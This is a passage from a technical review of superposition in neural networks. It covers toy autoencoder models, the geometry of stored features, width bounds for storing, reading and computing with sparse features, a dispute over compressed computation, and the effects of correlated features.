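A small phase diagram shows what happens to one extra feature, but in a large model, thousands of features interfere slightly with each other. Guo and colleagues trained ReLU output models on 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active per input, and varied the number of hidden dimensions.

Narrow models stored some of these identical features and barely represented the rest. Even so, they always stored more features than they had dimensions. As the width increased, the proportion of stored features rose continuously until the model stored all of them, whereas the theoretical two-feature diagram shows abrupt changes.

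The same trade-off explains the change. Dropping a feature increases the loss by the same amount at any width, but the interference caused by storing it shrinks as the model gets wider and grows with the number of active features. Storing every feature becomes worthwhile at a width roughly proportional to E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features, equal to pn here. When some features were more common than others, the narrow models tended to drop the rarest, and storing all of the features required a greater width.

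## How do features arrange themselves in the toy model?

Features that share dimensions can do so in many ways. Two of them can point in opposite directions along a line, or five can form a pentagon in a plane. Elhage and colleagues compared such arrangements by calculating what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. They called this fraction the feature's dimensionality:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / (the sum, over every feature j including i, of (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²)

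Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length one. The numerator measures how strongly the model represents feature i, and the denominator measures how far all the features, including i itself, extend along ŵᵢ. Multiplying both by |wᵢ|² gives the capacity formula of Scherlis and colleagues, so dimensionality and capacity are the same quantity.

For two features of length one in opposite directions, each feature has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1 with the other, so its dimensionality is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In an equilateral triangle, each feature has a dot product of −1/2 with the other two, which gives 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In a regular pentagon, each feature has a dot product of 0.31 with two of the others and −0.81 with the remaining two, which gives 1/2.5 = 2/5. The dimensionalities in each shape add up to the number of dimensions it occupies, which is one for the pair and two for the triangle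 and the pentagon.

### Four hundred features in thirty dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained ReLU output models on 400 independent, equally important features with 30 hidden dimensions, and varied how sparse the features were. They first estimated the average number of dimensions per represented feature by dividing 30 by the sum of the squared lengths |wᵢ|² of the feature vectors. This average fell as the features became sparser, but it stayed close to 1 over one wide range of sparsity and close to 1/2 over another. When it was close to 1/2, the features had formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

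"Toy Models of Superposition" then plotted the dimensionality of each feature separately. Many values clustered at a few simple fractions, each matching a geometric shape. Features the model had not learned had a dimensionality of 0.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature | Features stored if the shape filled all 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 40 |
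| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 45 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 60 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 75 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45°) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 80 |

These shapes fit into 30 dimensions because each occupies its own small subspace, at right angles to the others. Features in different subspaces do not interfere. Mathematicians call the combined shape a tegum product.

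The triangular bipyramid provides evidence for this description. It spreads five points out in three dimensions as a triangle with one point above it and one below. If five features shared the space equally, each would have a dimensionality of 3/5, but Elhage and colleagues found no cluster at that value. They found features at 2/3 and 1/2 together, as one would expect if the bipyramid is a triangle and an opposite pair on a line perpendicular to it. They suggest that such divisions help the model because they limit how many features can interfere at once.

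### Repelling points on a sphere

The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons would settle on the surface of a sphere if they all repelled one another. Suppose every stored feature has a direction of length one, the biases are zero and only one feature is active at a time. Storing a fixed number of features then contributes a fixed amount to the loss, and the only part that depends on their arrangement is

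Σ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

summed over all pairs of different features. Each direction is a point on a sphere in m dimensions, and this sum acts like an energy that rises as points crowd together. The analogy helps to explain the square antiprism, an unfamiliar shape that is also the solution for eight electrons on an ordinary sphere.

Electrons repel each other at any distance, but this energy is zero for two directions that are at least 90° apart. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can all be at least 90° apart, and m opposite pairs reach that limit. A model can therefore store up to 2m features without positive interference, which probably helps explain why opposite pairs appear over such a wide range of sparsity. Storing more than 2m features requires some positive interference, as in the pentagon.

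The analogy ignores inputs on which several features are active. If two features in an opposite pair are active together, each lowers the other's reading by its full value. In a triangle it lowers the reading by only half its value, and in a tetrahedron by a third. Triangles and tetrahedra store fewer features per dimension than opposite pairs, but their features interfere less when active together, so they are better suited to less sparse data.

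### Jumps during training

The arrangement forms in jumps. Elhage and colleagues followed one model in which every feature ended up in an opposite pair. Some features kept nearly the same dimensionality for a while, then jumped to another value or swapped places. The loss dropped very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps like these.

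Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, identified the shapes involved in some of these jumps. They studied models with two hidden dimensions and exactly one active feature per input, and derived an exact formula for the loss. They proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero, with any leftover features having zero weights. For six features, a pentagon that omits one of them has a loss of 0.069, and a hexagon has a loss of 0.048. In experiments, training tended to stay near such polygons while the loss was level, and the loss dropped when the feature directions rearranged.

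Each drop also came with a rise in the local learning coefficient, a measure of how complex a solution is. The coefficient is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon. In the pentagon, the omitted feature's two weights and bias can vary a little without affecting the loss. In the hexagon, all three affect the loss, and each adds one half to the coefficient.

Chen and colleagues relate this pattern to Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights and revises the probabilities as data arrive. With N training examples, it roughly favours the arrangement with the lowest value of

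N × (loss) + (local learning coefficient) × ln N

A simple arrangement is more probable when N is small, but the first term grows faster as N increases, so an arrangement with a lower loss eventually becomes more probable. Chen and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the probabilities shift between polygons in this way. They propose that a similar Bayesian shift underlies each jump in ordinary training. This remains a hypothesis, because gradient descent follows the slope of the loss and never calculates these probabilities.

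### Why the dimensionalities are simple fractions

The clustering at simple fractions partly follows from a fact about matrices. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) prove that if a model uses all its room, so that the dimensionalities add up to m, the features must divide into groups that occupy subspaces at right angles to one another.

The proof uses the matrix F = WWᵀ, which combines all the feature directions. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that Dᵢ is at most wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ, and these upper limits always add up to m. If the dimensionalities also add up to m, each must equal its limit. This requires Fwᵢ = λwᵢ for some number λ, so F scales wᵢ without turning it. Because F is symmetric, any two features with different values of λ are at right angles.

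Features that share a value of λ form a tight frame, which means they are spread evenly enough that their squared dot products with any unit vector in their subspace add up to λ. If the features all have the same length, each one's dimensionality is the subspace's dimension divided by the number of features, so five features in a plane each have a dimensionality of 2/5.

Ivanov and colleagues found by experiment that their trained models used approximately all of the available dimensions. In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions, the features' dimensionalities added up to approximately m, the number of hidden dimensions. The fit was slightly worse for very sparse features, a few of which were spread over several subspaces.

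The theorem does not explain why the groups are small. A single tight frame of all 400 features would also use all 30 dimensions, with a dimensionality of 0.075 for each feature. Different shapes can also have the same dimensionality. Eight features at the corners of a cube have a dimensionality of 3/8, just as in the square antiprism.

Scherlis and colleagues had already proved that a model using all its capacity must divide its features into such groups. The groups need not be small, since in their quadratic model all the features that share dimensions belong to one large group. Within a group, the squared length of each feature's direction must be proportional to that feature's capacity, but separate groups can have different scales. The freedom to use different scales brings no benefit in the quadratic model but seems to help the ReLU output model. The small shapes therefore depend on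 the task and the architecture, even among models that use all their capacity.

### What happens with thousands of features

The arrangements also seem to depend on the model's size. Cowsik and colleagues studied models with up to 8,192 independent, identical features and separate weights for storing and reading them. As the number of features grew, the trained models became more symmetric. Every output multiplied its own feature by nearly the same amount, had nearly the same negative bias and received nearly the same amount of interference.

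To test whether a few large overlaps caused most of the interference, they calculated a ratio for each output. They summed the cubed absolute values of its overlaps with other features, then divided by the 3/2 power of the sum of the squared overlaps. In an opposite pair, a single overlap causes all the interference, so the ratio is 1 whatever the model's size. In a triangle it is about 0.71. In the trained models, even the largest ratio fell towards zero as the number of features increased, which suggests that many weak overlaps had replaced the small shapes.

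The sum of many weak, independent contributions is close to a normal distribution. Cowsik and colleagues assumed that the symmetry and the normal distribution hold exactly, which leaves only three numbers to determine the loss. They are the multiplier on each feature, the bias, and the standard deviation σ of the interference, measured relative to the multiplier. Training can choose the first two freely, but Cowsik and colleagues proved a limit on the third:

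σ² ≥ (p/3 − p²/4)(n/m − 1)

The first factor is the variance of a single feature. With 10,000 features, 1,000 dimensions and p = 0.005, σ is at least 0.12, while feature values lie between 0 and 1. Doubling the number of dimensions lowers this minimum to 0.08.

To reach the limit, they built weights by hand from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of 1s and −1s whose rows are all at right angles. The overlaps between features in the resulting model form an intricate repeating pattern, while those in the trained models look like random noise. Both kinds of model still had almost exactly the same loss, so the trained models were about as good as any symmetric arrangement can be. Weights that reach the limit again correspond to a tight frame, but all n features are in one group and each has a dimensionality of m/n.

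However, models with equal losses may arrange their features differently. The narrow models of Guo and colleagues, which use a single weight matrix, break the symmetry by dropping some of their identical features. Cowsik and colleagues' formula still gives nearly the right loss for such models. When the interference is overwhelming, the formula predicts a loss of about p/3 per feature, which is also roughly the loss from dropping a sparse feature.

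Guo and colleagues therefore allowed for two groups of features. In their approximation, r features have directions of equal length and the rest have none. They treat the interference as normally distributed, with the smallest variance that the Welch bound allows, and then find the value of r that minimises the loss. The results agreed well with trained models of 10,000 features. In wide models, where r equals n, the loss is roughly proportional to

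E² ln(n/E) / (mn)

where E is the average number of active features. Doubling the width therefore halves the loss. In narrow models the width makes little difference, because most of the loss comes from dropped features.

This approximation fits the experiments but is not a proof, and it fails when some features are active more often than others. It predicted that the loss of very wide models would not change as the frequencies became more uneven, but trained models did better. They gave the more frequent features a larger share of the dimensions, whereas the approximation shares the dimensions equally.

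### Which features can the model recover?

Ivanitskiy and colleagues take the feature directions as given, so their results do not involve training. They show that suitable biases usually make it possible to identify which on/off features are active, but this guarantee requires the features to be independent and equally likely to be active.

They also proved guarantees that hold for every input with at most k active features, however those features are correlated. The strongest is for directions that form an equiangular tight frame, in which the cosine between any two has the same absolute value c, the smallest overlap that the Welch bound allows. When there are at least two more features than dimensions, the largest k for which this guarantee holds is ⌊⌈1/c⌉/2⌋.

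One of the paper's examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, where c is 1/7 and the largest safe k is 3. With suitable biases, the model can identify any three active features, but no choice of biases works for every set of four. The model still identifies many larger sets correctly, including one with six active features that the paper illustrates. In general, a guarantee for every input allows at most about √m active features, far fewer than the m/log n that are usually safe when features are independent.

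### What the proofs are worth

| Result | Status | Does it need equal, independent features? |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensionalities cluster at simple fractions | Observed with 400 features in 30 dimensions | The experiment used them |
| Regular polygons are critical points | Proved for two dimensions and one active feature per input | They must be equal, but are not independent, since only one can be active |
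| Features divide into tight frames if their dimensionalities add up to m | Proved for any weight matrix | No |
| Dimensionalities in trained models add up to about m | Observed in 3,200 runs | The experiment used them |
| Large models treat identical features alike | Observed by Cowsik and colleagues, but not in the narrow models of Guo and colleagues | Yes |
| Interference has a minimum variance | Proved for weights that multiply every feature equally | Yes |
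| Wide models represent every feature and narrow ones only some | Observed, with an approximate explanation | Independent and equally important, but not equally frequent |
| The model can identify active on/off features in random inputs | Proved for given directions with little overlap | Independent and equally frequent |
| The model can identify any small set of active on/off features | Proved for given directions | No |

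Elhage and colleagues wrote that the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and thought there was a good chance that it was partly specific to their model. One of their experiments shows how much it depends on the features being equally frequent. They trained models on five features in two dimensions, each with an activation probability of 0.05, and the features formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the other four moved closer, until the pentagon suddenly collapsed into two opposite pairs and the model dropped the fifth feature. They had to train several models at each setting because gradient descent often got stuck in worse arrangements.

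Features in a language model surely differ in importance and frequency, and many occur together, so one could object that a proof about identical, independent features describes a situation that never arises. This is a strong objection to looking for pentagons in language models. The large toy models of Cowsik and colleagues strengthen it, since the small shapes seem to vanish in them even though the features are still identical and independent.

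The objection is weaker against the theory as a whole, because an exact solution shows which assumption each pattern depends on. The proofs show that the division into groups requires only that the dimensionalities add up to m, while the simple fractions also require features of equal length within each group. If features differ, the dimensionalities can therefore stop being simple fractions while the groups remain. An experiment on the original toy model could not have separated the two patterns, since they appeared together.

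The hand-built weights of Cowsik and colleagues also illustrate that a regular pattern in a network's weights is not enough to show that the network relies on it. Someone who found their rug-like pattern in a trained network might spend months trying to explain it, even though weights without the pattern perform equally well.

Researchers can know that a pattern depends on an assumption without knowing what replaces it when the assumption fails. Guo and colleagues corrected their approximation for unequal frequencies, but the correction is accurate only when the differences are small. Elhage and colleagues said in 2022 that they were far from a comprehensive theory of unequal features. The theorem about tight frames doesn't require features to be equal or independent, but it applies only to a network that uses all its capacity. Ivanov and colleagues have checked this only in toy models, and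 checking it in a language model would require a reliable list of the model's feature directions.

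## Is storing features the same as reading them or computing with them?

The ReLU output model only has to reproduce its input, but later layers of a real network have to use the features that earlier layers stored. How many features fit depends on how they are used. If only a few features are active at a time, the number that a layer can store or read grows exponentially with its width, while the number of new features it can compute grows only about as fast as the square of its width. Most of these results assume that at most k features are active on any one input.

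### Storing features

Storage only requires that some decoder could recover the features, however much work that takes. The first requirement is enough nearly orthogonal directions. In a standard construction that Garg and colleagues use, a coin flip sets each coordinate of each direction to 1/√m or −1/√m. The chance that two such directions have a cosine larger than μ in size is at most 2e^(−mμ²/2). With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, so with probability at least 1 − δ no pair exceeds μ if

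m ≥ (2/μ²)(2 ln n + ln(1/δ))

For μ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a million directions need about 6,400 dimensions, and a billion need only about 9,200.

Compressed sensing guarantees that, with suitable directions, such as random ones, a width of order k log(n/k) is enough to exactly recover every input with at most k of n features active. Small overlaps between pairs of directions do not guarantee that a decoder can separate a sum of many of them. The usual decoder, basis pursuit, considers the infinitely many sets of feature values that would produce the same activations and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum.

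The method works if the encoder roughly preserves the length of every vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. If two different inputs each have k active features, their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, so the encoder must map them to different activations.

A counting argument explains the form of the bound. There are at least (n/k)^k ways to choose which k of the n features are active, and the logarithm of this number is k log(n/k). If each activation can take only a limited number of distinguishable values, each dimension carries limited information, so a layer with many fewer than k log(n/k) dimensions could not represent every choice distinctly. Shi and colleagues point out that width alone would not impose this limit if activations had unlimited precision.

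### Reading features with one linear map

A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations and cannot run basis pursuit, so it can use a feature immediately only if a fixed weighted sum recovers that feature's value. Garg and colleagues call this linear accessibility and distinguish it from linear representation, which only requires the activations to be a sum of feature directions. They asked how wide a layer must be for one linear map to read every feature to within ε on every input with at most k active features.

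The answer is nearly quadratic in the number of active features. The total number of features enters only through a logarithm.

The upper limit follows from the packing calculation. If no cosine exceeds ε/k, then k active features with values between −1 and 1 add at most ε of interference to any reading. Setting μ = ε/k in the packing formula gives a width of order (k²/ε²) log n.

Proving that a much narrower layer would fail is harder, because the decoder may read a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it. The proof uses the n × n matrix of every reading direction's response to every stored feature. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most the layer's width, m. By a theorem of Alon, a matrix like this can have low rank only if some of its other entries are large. So if m is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair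 that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that at least 2k features interfere this strongly with one reading. At least k of them shift that reading in the same direction, and when those k are all active, the error exceeds ε. The layer therefore needs a width of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) or more.

Garg and colleagues also proved that adding a bias and a ReLU does not reduce this requirement for on/off features. This is compatible with the two-feature example, where a ReLU helped greatly. That example averaged the error over random inputs, while the theorem requires success on every combination.

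Under the theorem, a reading direction has to be nearly orthogonal to the directions that store other features, but those storage directions can be close to one another. Garg and colleagues built an example by adding one long vector to every storage direction and a second long vector to every reading direction. All the storage directions then point almost the same way, and each is nearly orthogonal to the direction that reads it, but the linear map works. This cannot happen if all the vectors have length close to one.

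### Most inputs are easier than the worst input

The quadratic cost comes from combinations in which all the interference pushes one way. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, calculated what happens when the active features are fixed first and their directions are random. The interference terms then have random signs and largely cancel, so their total is typically about √(k/m). Without other noise, every reading is accurate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

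m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

This width is linear in k. For a million features with 50 active, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, it is about 7,600, compared with about 640,000 from the packing argument for all combinations. Ivanitskiy and colleagues have a result of the same form, that about m/log n independent on/off features can usually be active at once.

The two guarantees do not conflict. A network's directions are fixed once training ends, and at the smaller width some combinations of 50 features would probably fail, which matters only if those combinations occur. Vompa's simulations matched the theory closely when failures were rare, but they also used random directions and randomly chosen active features. A trained network could do better if it separates features that often occur together, or worse if it places them badly.

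| Decoder | Width, ignoring constants | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation | k log(n/k) is enough | Exact recovery of every combination, with suitable directions |
| One linear map | k² log n is enough, and (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary | Every combination, to within a fixed error |
| Linear map, bias and ReLU | (k²/log k) log(n/k) is still necessary | Detecting on/off features in every combination |
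| One linear map, random directions | k log n is enough | Any one combination, with a small chance of failure |

### Computing absolute values

Elhage and colleagues also trained a toy model to compute the absolute value of each of its 100 input features. The features were sparse, ranged from −1 to 1, and varied in importance. The model had 40 hidden neurons and the form ReLU(W₂ReLU(W₁x) + b). Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), computing an absolute value exactly takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features exactly.

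When the features were dense, each neuron handled a single feature. As the features became sparser, neurons began to handle several each, and the model computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, some neurons still handled one feature while others were highly polysemantic.

Some of the shared neurons used unequal weights, which put most of the interference in one feature's output, where another neuron can remove it. Suppose a neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight ½, and contributes to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. When either feature is active alone with a value of 1, its own output is correctly 1. B also adds 0.25 to A's output, while A adds 4 to B's. A second neuron that responds to A can subtract more than 4 from B's output, and the final ReLU turns the negative total into zero.

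### Computing every AND

In the absolute-value model, each feature has its own input and output axis, and the features share only the hidden neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) wanted a theory that also covers inputs already in superposition. Their main task, universal AND, is to compute, for every pair of n on/off features, whether both are active. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which requires 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

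Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features with weight 1 and gives it a bias of −1, so it responds when at least two features in its subset are active. To find the AND of two features, one averages the neurons connected to both.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each connects to any feature with probability 5%. On average, 25 neurons connect to both features in a pair. If both features are active along with three others, the expected reading is 1.15. If only one of the pair is active with the same three others, the expected reading is 0.15, because a neuron responds only if it also connects to one of those three. If neither is active, it is below 0.01. For a fixed number of active features, the required number of neurons grows only as a power of log n.

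If the inputs are in superposition, the first weight matrix can read them and form the random subsets in one step. The theorem for this case gives a width of about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors, but the paper's abstract gives n^(2/3).

When such layers are chained, small errors in one layer's output grow in the next. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the AND layers with error-correction layers that shrink the interference. These correction layers work only while n is at most about m^1.5, so the width m must be at least about n^(2/3). With them, a deep network can imitate a large circuit of logic gates on almost all inputs that keep few of its gates active.

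### A limit on computation

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a lower bound on the number of neurons a layer needs by counting the tasks a network might have to perform. In their setup, the architecture is fixed, and the weights determine which n′ pairs of features the network combines with AND and the order in which it outputs the results. Different lists of pairs need different weights, so the weights must contain enough bits to specify any possible list, which takes on the order of n′ log n′ bits. A layer with m inputs and m outputs has m² weights, so with a fixed number of bits per weight and a fixed number of layers, m must be at least of order √(n′ log n′). A layer with m neurons can therefore compute at most about m²/log m of these ANDs.

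The same bound applies even if a layer only rearranges features. Specifying an arbitrary order for a million features takes about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, a single square layer would need at least 1,520 neurons to store that many bits, no matter how few features are active.

The same bound holds if the network may be wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. Adler and Shavit count only tasks that differ on enough inputs to be distinguishable despite these errors, and enough such tasks remain to prove the bound.

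They also gave a construction that nearly reaches the limit, using about √n′ log n′ neurons and a fixed number of layers. It works as follows when each input appears in only one AND:

1. Each input feature has a codeword, a small random set of neurons that it activates. Averaging those neurons gives about 1 if the feature is active and a value close to 0 otherwise.
2. Each required AND gets a new random codeword. The network sends both of its inputs to that codeword, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so the whole codeword stays active only if both inputs were.
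3. Averaging over the codeword shrinks the stray activity from other codewords that share some of its neurons. The network writes the result into a fresh codeword for the next layer and removes the remaining noise with a threshold.

The intermediate steps use large matrices, but multiplying these together in advance leaves only m × m matrices in the finished network. Inputs that appear in many ANDs must be handled differently because their codewords would interfere too often. The basic version allows two active inputs, and the resources required grow exponentially with the number allowed.

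Universal AND produces about n²/2 outputs from very few neurons, but this does not contradict the lower bound. For a given n there is only one universal AND function, so its weights do not have to specify which pairs to compute. The neuron count also excludes the weights that read each pair, which form a separate matrix with one row per output. Adler and Shavit, by contrast, require the outputs to be back in superposition, ready for another layer of the same width.

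### The compressed-computation dispute

These constructions use weights that people designed. In 2025, Braun and colleagues appeared to have an example with trained weights, which they had built to test methods for splitting a network's weights into meaningful parts. The network had 100 sparse input features, with values between −1 and 1, and only 50 ReLU neurons. The target output for each feature was xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A residual connection, which copies a layer's input straight to its output, supplied the xᵢ, so the neurons apparently had to compute the 100 ReLU functions.

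If each neuron handled one feature perfectly and the network ignored the other 50, the average squared error per feature would be 0.0833, after dividing by p. The trained network reached about 0.06. It also treated all 100 features alike and spread each over several neurons, so 50 neurons appeared to be computing 100 functions.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to the residual connection. Braun and colleagues had embedded the features along fixed random directions in 1,000 dimensions and read the outputs along the same directions. These directions overlap slightly, so the residual connection returned each feature plus a little of the others. The neurons had to correct for this mixing, so their actual target was ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the features.

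Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on this target and reproduced the original results. A random symmetric M gave almost the same loss. When they set M to zero, the network's loss no longer fell below 0.0833. As they increased the size of M from zero, the loss fell almost linearly at first and later rose.

Braun and colleagues suggested that the residual connection only helped training to find a good solution. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with the mixing and then continued training without it. The loss immediately rose to 0.0833 or higher, so the network had not learned a better way to compute the ReLU functions.

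The eigenvalue argument for the linear toy model shows that sharing neurons could barely improve on ignoring half the features. The neurons' contribution to the output is W_out h, where h holds 50 activations, so it always lies in a 50-dimensional subspace of the 100-dimensional output space. Whatever the first layer does, the loss must include the part of the target outside that subspace. For independent ReLU targets, this part adds at least 1/12 − p/32 per feature, or about 0.083 when p = 0.01.

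Mixing changes this limit because it multiplies the target's average square by about 1 + 2λ + 2λ² along an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ. Moderately negative eigenvalues make the target smaller, so leaving out those directions adds less error, and the network can use its neurons on the others. For random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the limit falls to about 0.058, just below what the trained network achieved. Bhagat and colleagues did find that the neurons' weights lay mostly in the subspace where M has positive eigenvalues, though they could not fully explain the learned solution.

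Braun and colleagues had also suspected that their network might not be a standard case of computation in superposition, because its performance seemed to depend too little on sparsity. Bhagat and colleagues attributed this impression to testing each network only at the sparsity it was trained on. Braun and colleagues' more basic mistake was misidentifying the function that the neurons were learning, even though they had chosen every feature themselves.

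### Changing the loss

A year later, in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), the latter of whom had also worked on the reanalysis, got a similar network to share its neurons. They removed the residual connection, so the target was ReLU(x), and set p = 0.02, so two of the 100 features were active on average. Under squared error, the network learned only half the features. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well.

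Raising errors to the fourth power penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones. One error of 1 has a smaller total square than sixteen errors of 0.3 (1 against 1.44), but a much larger total fourth power (1 against 0.13). Every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, gave a similar solution. The network's fourth-power loss was about 1/28 of the loss from handling half the features perfectly and ignoring the others.

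Each feature had a codeword of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10–12 codewords. Moving one feature's hidden activations onto the neurons of another feature's codeword of the same length always switched the network's largest output to the second feature. The decoder was close to a single linear map, a scaled pseudoinverse of the encoder. A network rebuilt from the codewords and just three numbers (the encoder weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it and the decoder's scale) had a loss only 13% higher than the original's.

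This is strong evidence that the trained network computes with shared neurons, though only approximately. Its outputs are consistently smaller than the true ReLU values, which keeps interference on the inactive features small.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim write that until very recently no toy model had learned to compute in superposition through training. The absolute-value model, which was trained with squared error, seems to be a counterexample. Hänni and colleagues say that Elhage and colleagues' models involve almost no computation and depend on features of declining importance. The results probably also differ because of the output layer. The absolute-value model ends with a bias and a ReLU, so the subspace limit does not apply to it.

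The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not favour them. The constructions limit the error on nearly every allowed input, whereas training usually minimises the average error. In the compressed-computation network, for example, weights that share neurons exist, but they barely lower the squared error.

Hänni and colleagues give one reason to expect such weights in practice. They prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already contains approximate ANDs of all pairs of its inputs. Each AND can be read by adding the outputs of neurons whose weights on the two inputs have the same sign, subtracting the outputs of the others and rescaling. Training would only have to find these reading weights. But the same theorem implies that a probe could read an AND from a layer even if no later layer uses it, so a successful probe is weak evidence that the network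 computes with that feature.

Experiments so far suggest that training finds some of these designs and departs from others. According to Adler and Shavit, the codewords they assign to each output also appear in small networks trained by gradient descent. Their evidence comes from *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), in which Adler, Alistarh and Shavit read the codes directly from the weights. *Compressed Computation: Dense Circuits in a Toy Model of the Universal-AND Problem* (2025) instead reports dense circuits in one-layer networks trained on universal AND, unlike the sparse random connections that Hänni and colleagues proposed. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did find sparse codewords, but in a network with only one hidden layer and on a task with continuous values. They leave open whether training a deeper network would also produce error-correction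 layers, without which interference could build up across layers.

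## What changes when features are correlated?

Almost every toy model so far has assumed that knowing one feature is active gives no information about the others. But in real text, a passage that mentions Christmas often also mentions December, and a sentence in French is rarely also in Japanese. Such correlations change which arrangement of features gives the lowest loss, and can make interference useful.

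### Apart, side by side or merged

Elhage and colleagues trained their ReLU output model on correlated and anticorrelated sets of features. In a correlated set, the features were either all active or all zero for each input, but their values when active were independent. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature was active at a time.

The model arranged correlated features according to how much room it had. With plenty of room, it placed them at right angles, where they did not interfere. With less, it placed them side by side. Neighbouring features inflate each other's readings, but placing features that always appear together in opposite directions would be worse because they would cancel. With even less room, the model merged them into one direction. For a pair, this direction represents the principal component, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, but not the difference between the two values. Anticorrelated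 features tended to point in opposite directions, where they do not cancel because they never appear together.

In a larger model with two sets of correlated features, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal, although the model as a whole was in superposition. If language models behave similarly, the features active on any one topic may interfere little with each other, and researchers could study them with principal component analysis.

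The example of two features in one dimension shows why correlated features merge. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, both are active together with probability r, and active values are uniform between 0 and 1. If the features point in opposite directions, errors occur only when both are active. If they merge, each output is the average of the two values.

| Arrangement | Loss | Never together (r = 0) | Independent (r = 0.01) | Always together (r = 0.1) |
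|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions, with a ReLU | r/3 | 0 | 0.0033 | 0.033 |
| Merged into one direction | p/3 − r/4 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.0083 |
| One stored, the other predicted by its mean | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

The numbers are for p = 0.1. Opposite directions have a lower loss than merging when r/p is below 4/7, that is, when fewer than four in seven of the inputs containing one feature also contain the other. For independent features, r/p equals p, which gives the earlier threshold.

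Principal components and superposition are competing ways to use the same dimension. Representing two features in opposite directions stores x₁ − x₂, which is enough to recover both if only one is active at a time. The principal component of a correlated pair stores x₁ + x₂, which gives a good estimate of both features if they appear together. Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off in a model with two dimensions and three correlated pairs of features. When the features were very sparse, they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other. As the features became denser, the members of each pair moved closer and merged, until the model was doing ordinary principal component analysis.

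### The same autoencoder on real text

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) took their correlations from Wikipedia text, whereas Elhage and colleagues had invented theirs. They listed the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out common ones such as prepositions, and cut the text into blocks of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They turned each block into a bag-of-words vector, with a 1 for every listed word that appears in the block and a 0 for every other. This gave about 1.6 million training samples with realistic correlations and known features, since each feature is the presence of a word. They trained the ReLU output model to compress and reconstruct these vectors, with the linear version as a baseline.

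When features are correlated, overlap between their directions can help a model reconstruct them. If two features always have the same value x, a linear model with one dimension can give both the same direction, with length 1/√2. Each output is then ½x₁ + ½x₂, which equals x. Half of each output is interference from the other feature, and without it the output would be only x/2. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

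The same thing happens with more features. The best linear model keeps the top m principal components of its data, and the interference on feature i is then

(1 − |wᵢ|²)xᵢ − εᵢ

where εᵢ is the error in reconstructing that feature. If the data vary in no more than m directions, the error is zero, and the interference supplies exactly the part of xᵢ that the feature's own direction leaves out.

Correlation qualifies the earlier argument that overlap never helps in a linear model, because that argument assumed uncorrelated inputs. In general, the lowest loss a linear model can reach is the variance outside the top m principal components. This minimum was n − m for the uncorrelated features, but it can be close to zero for correlated ones, even when n is far larger than m.

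Prieto and colleagues say that a feature is in linear superposition if its direction overlaps with others and a linear decoder can still recover it. A researcher who finds overlapping directions in a network therefore cannot conclude that the network needs a nonlinearity to separate them. One could object to the name "superposition" here, because if twelve feature values always lie in a plane, two numbers describe them completely, and a model that stores them in two dimensions has not fit in any extra information.

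### When a ReLU model uses the overlap

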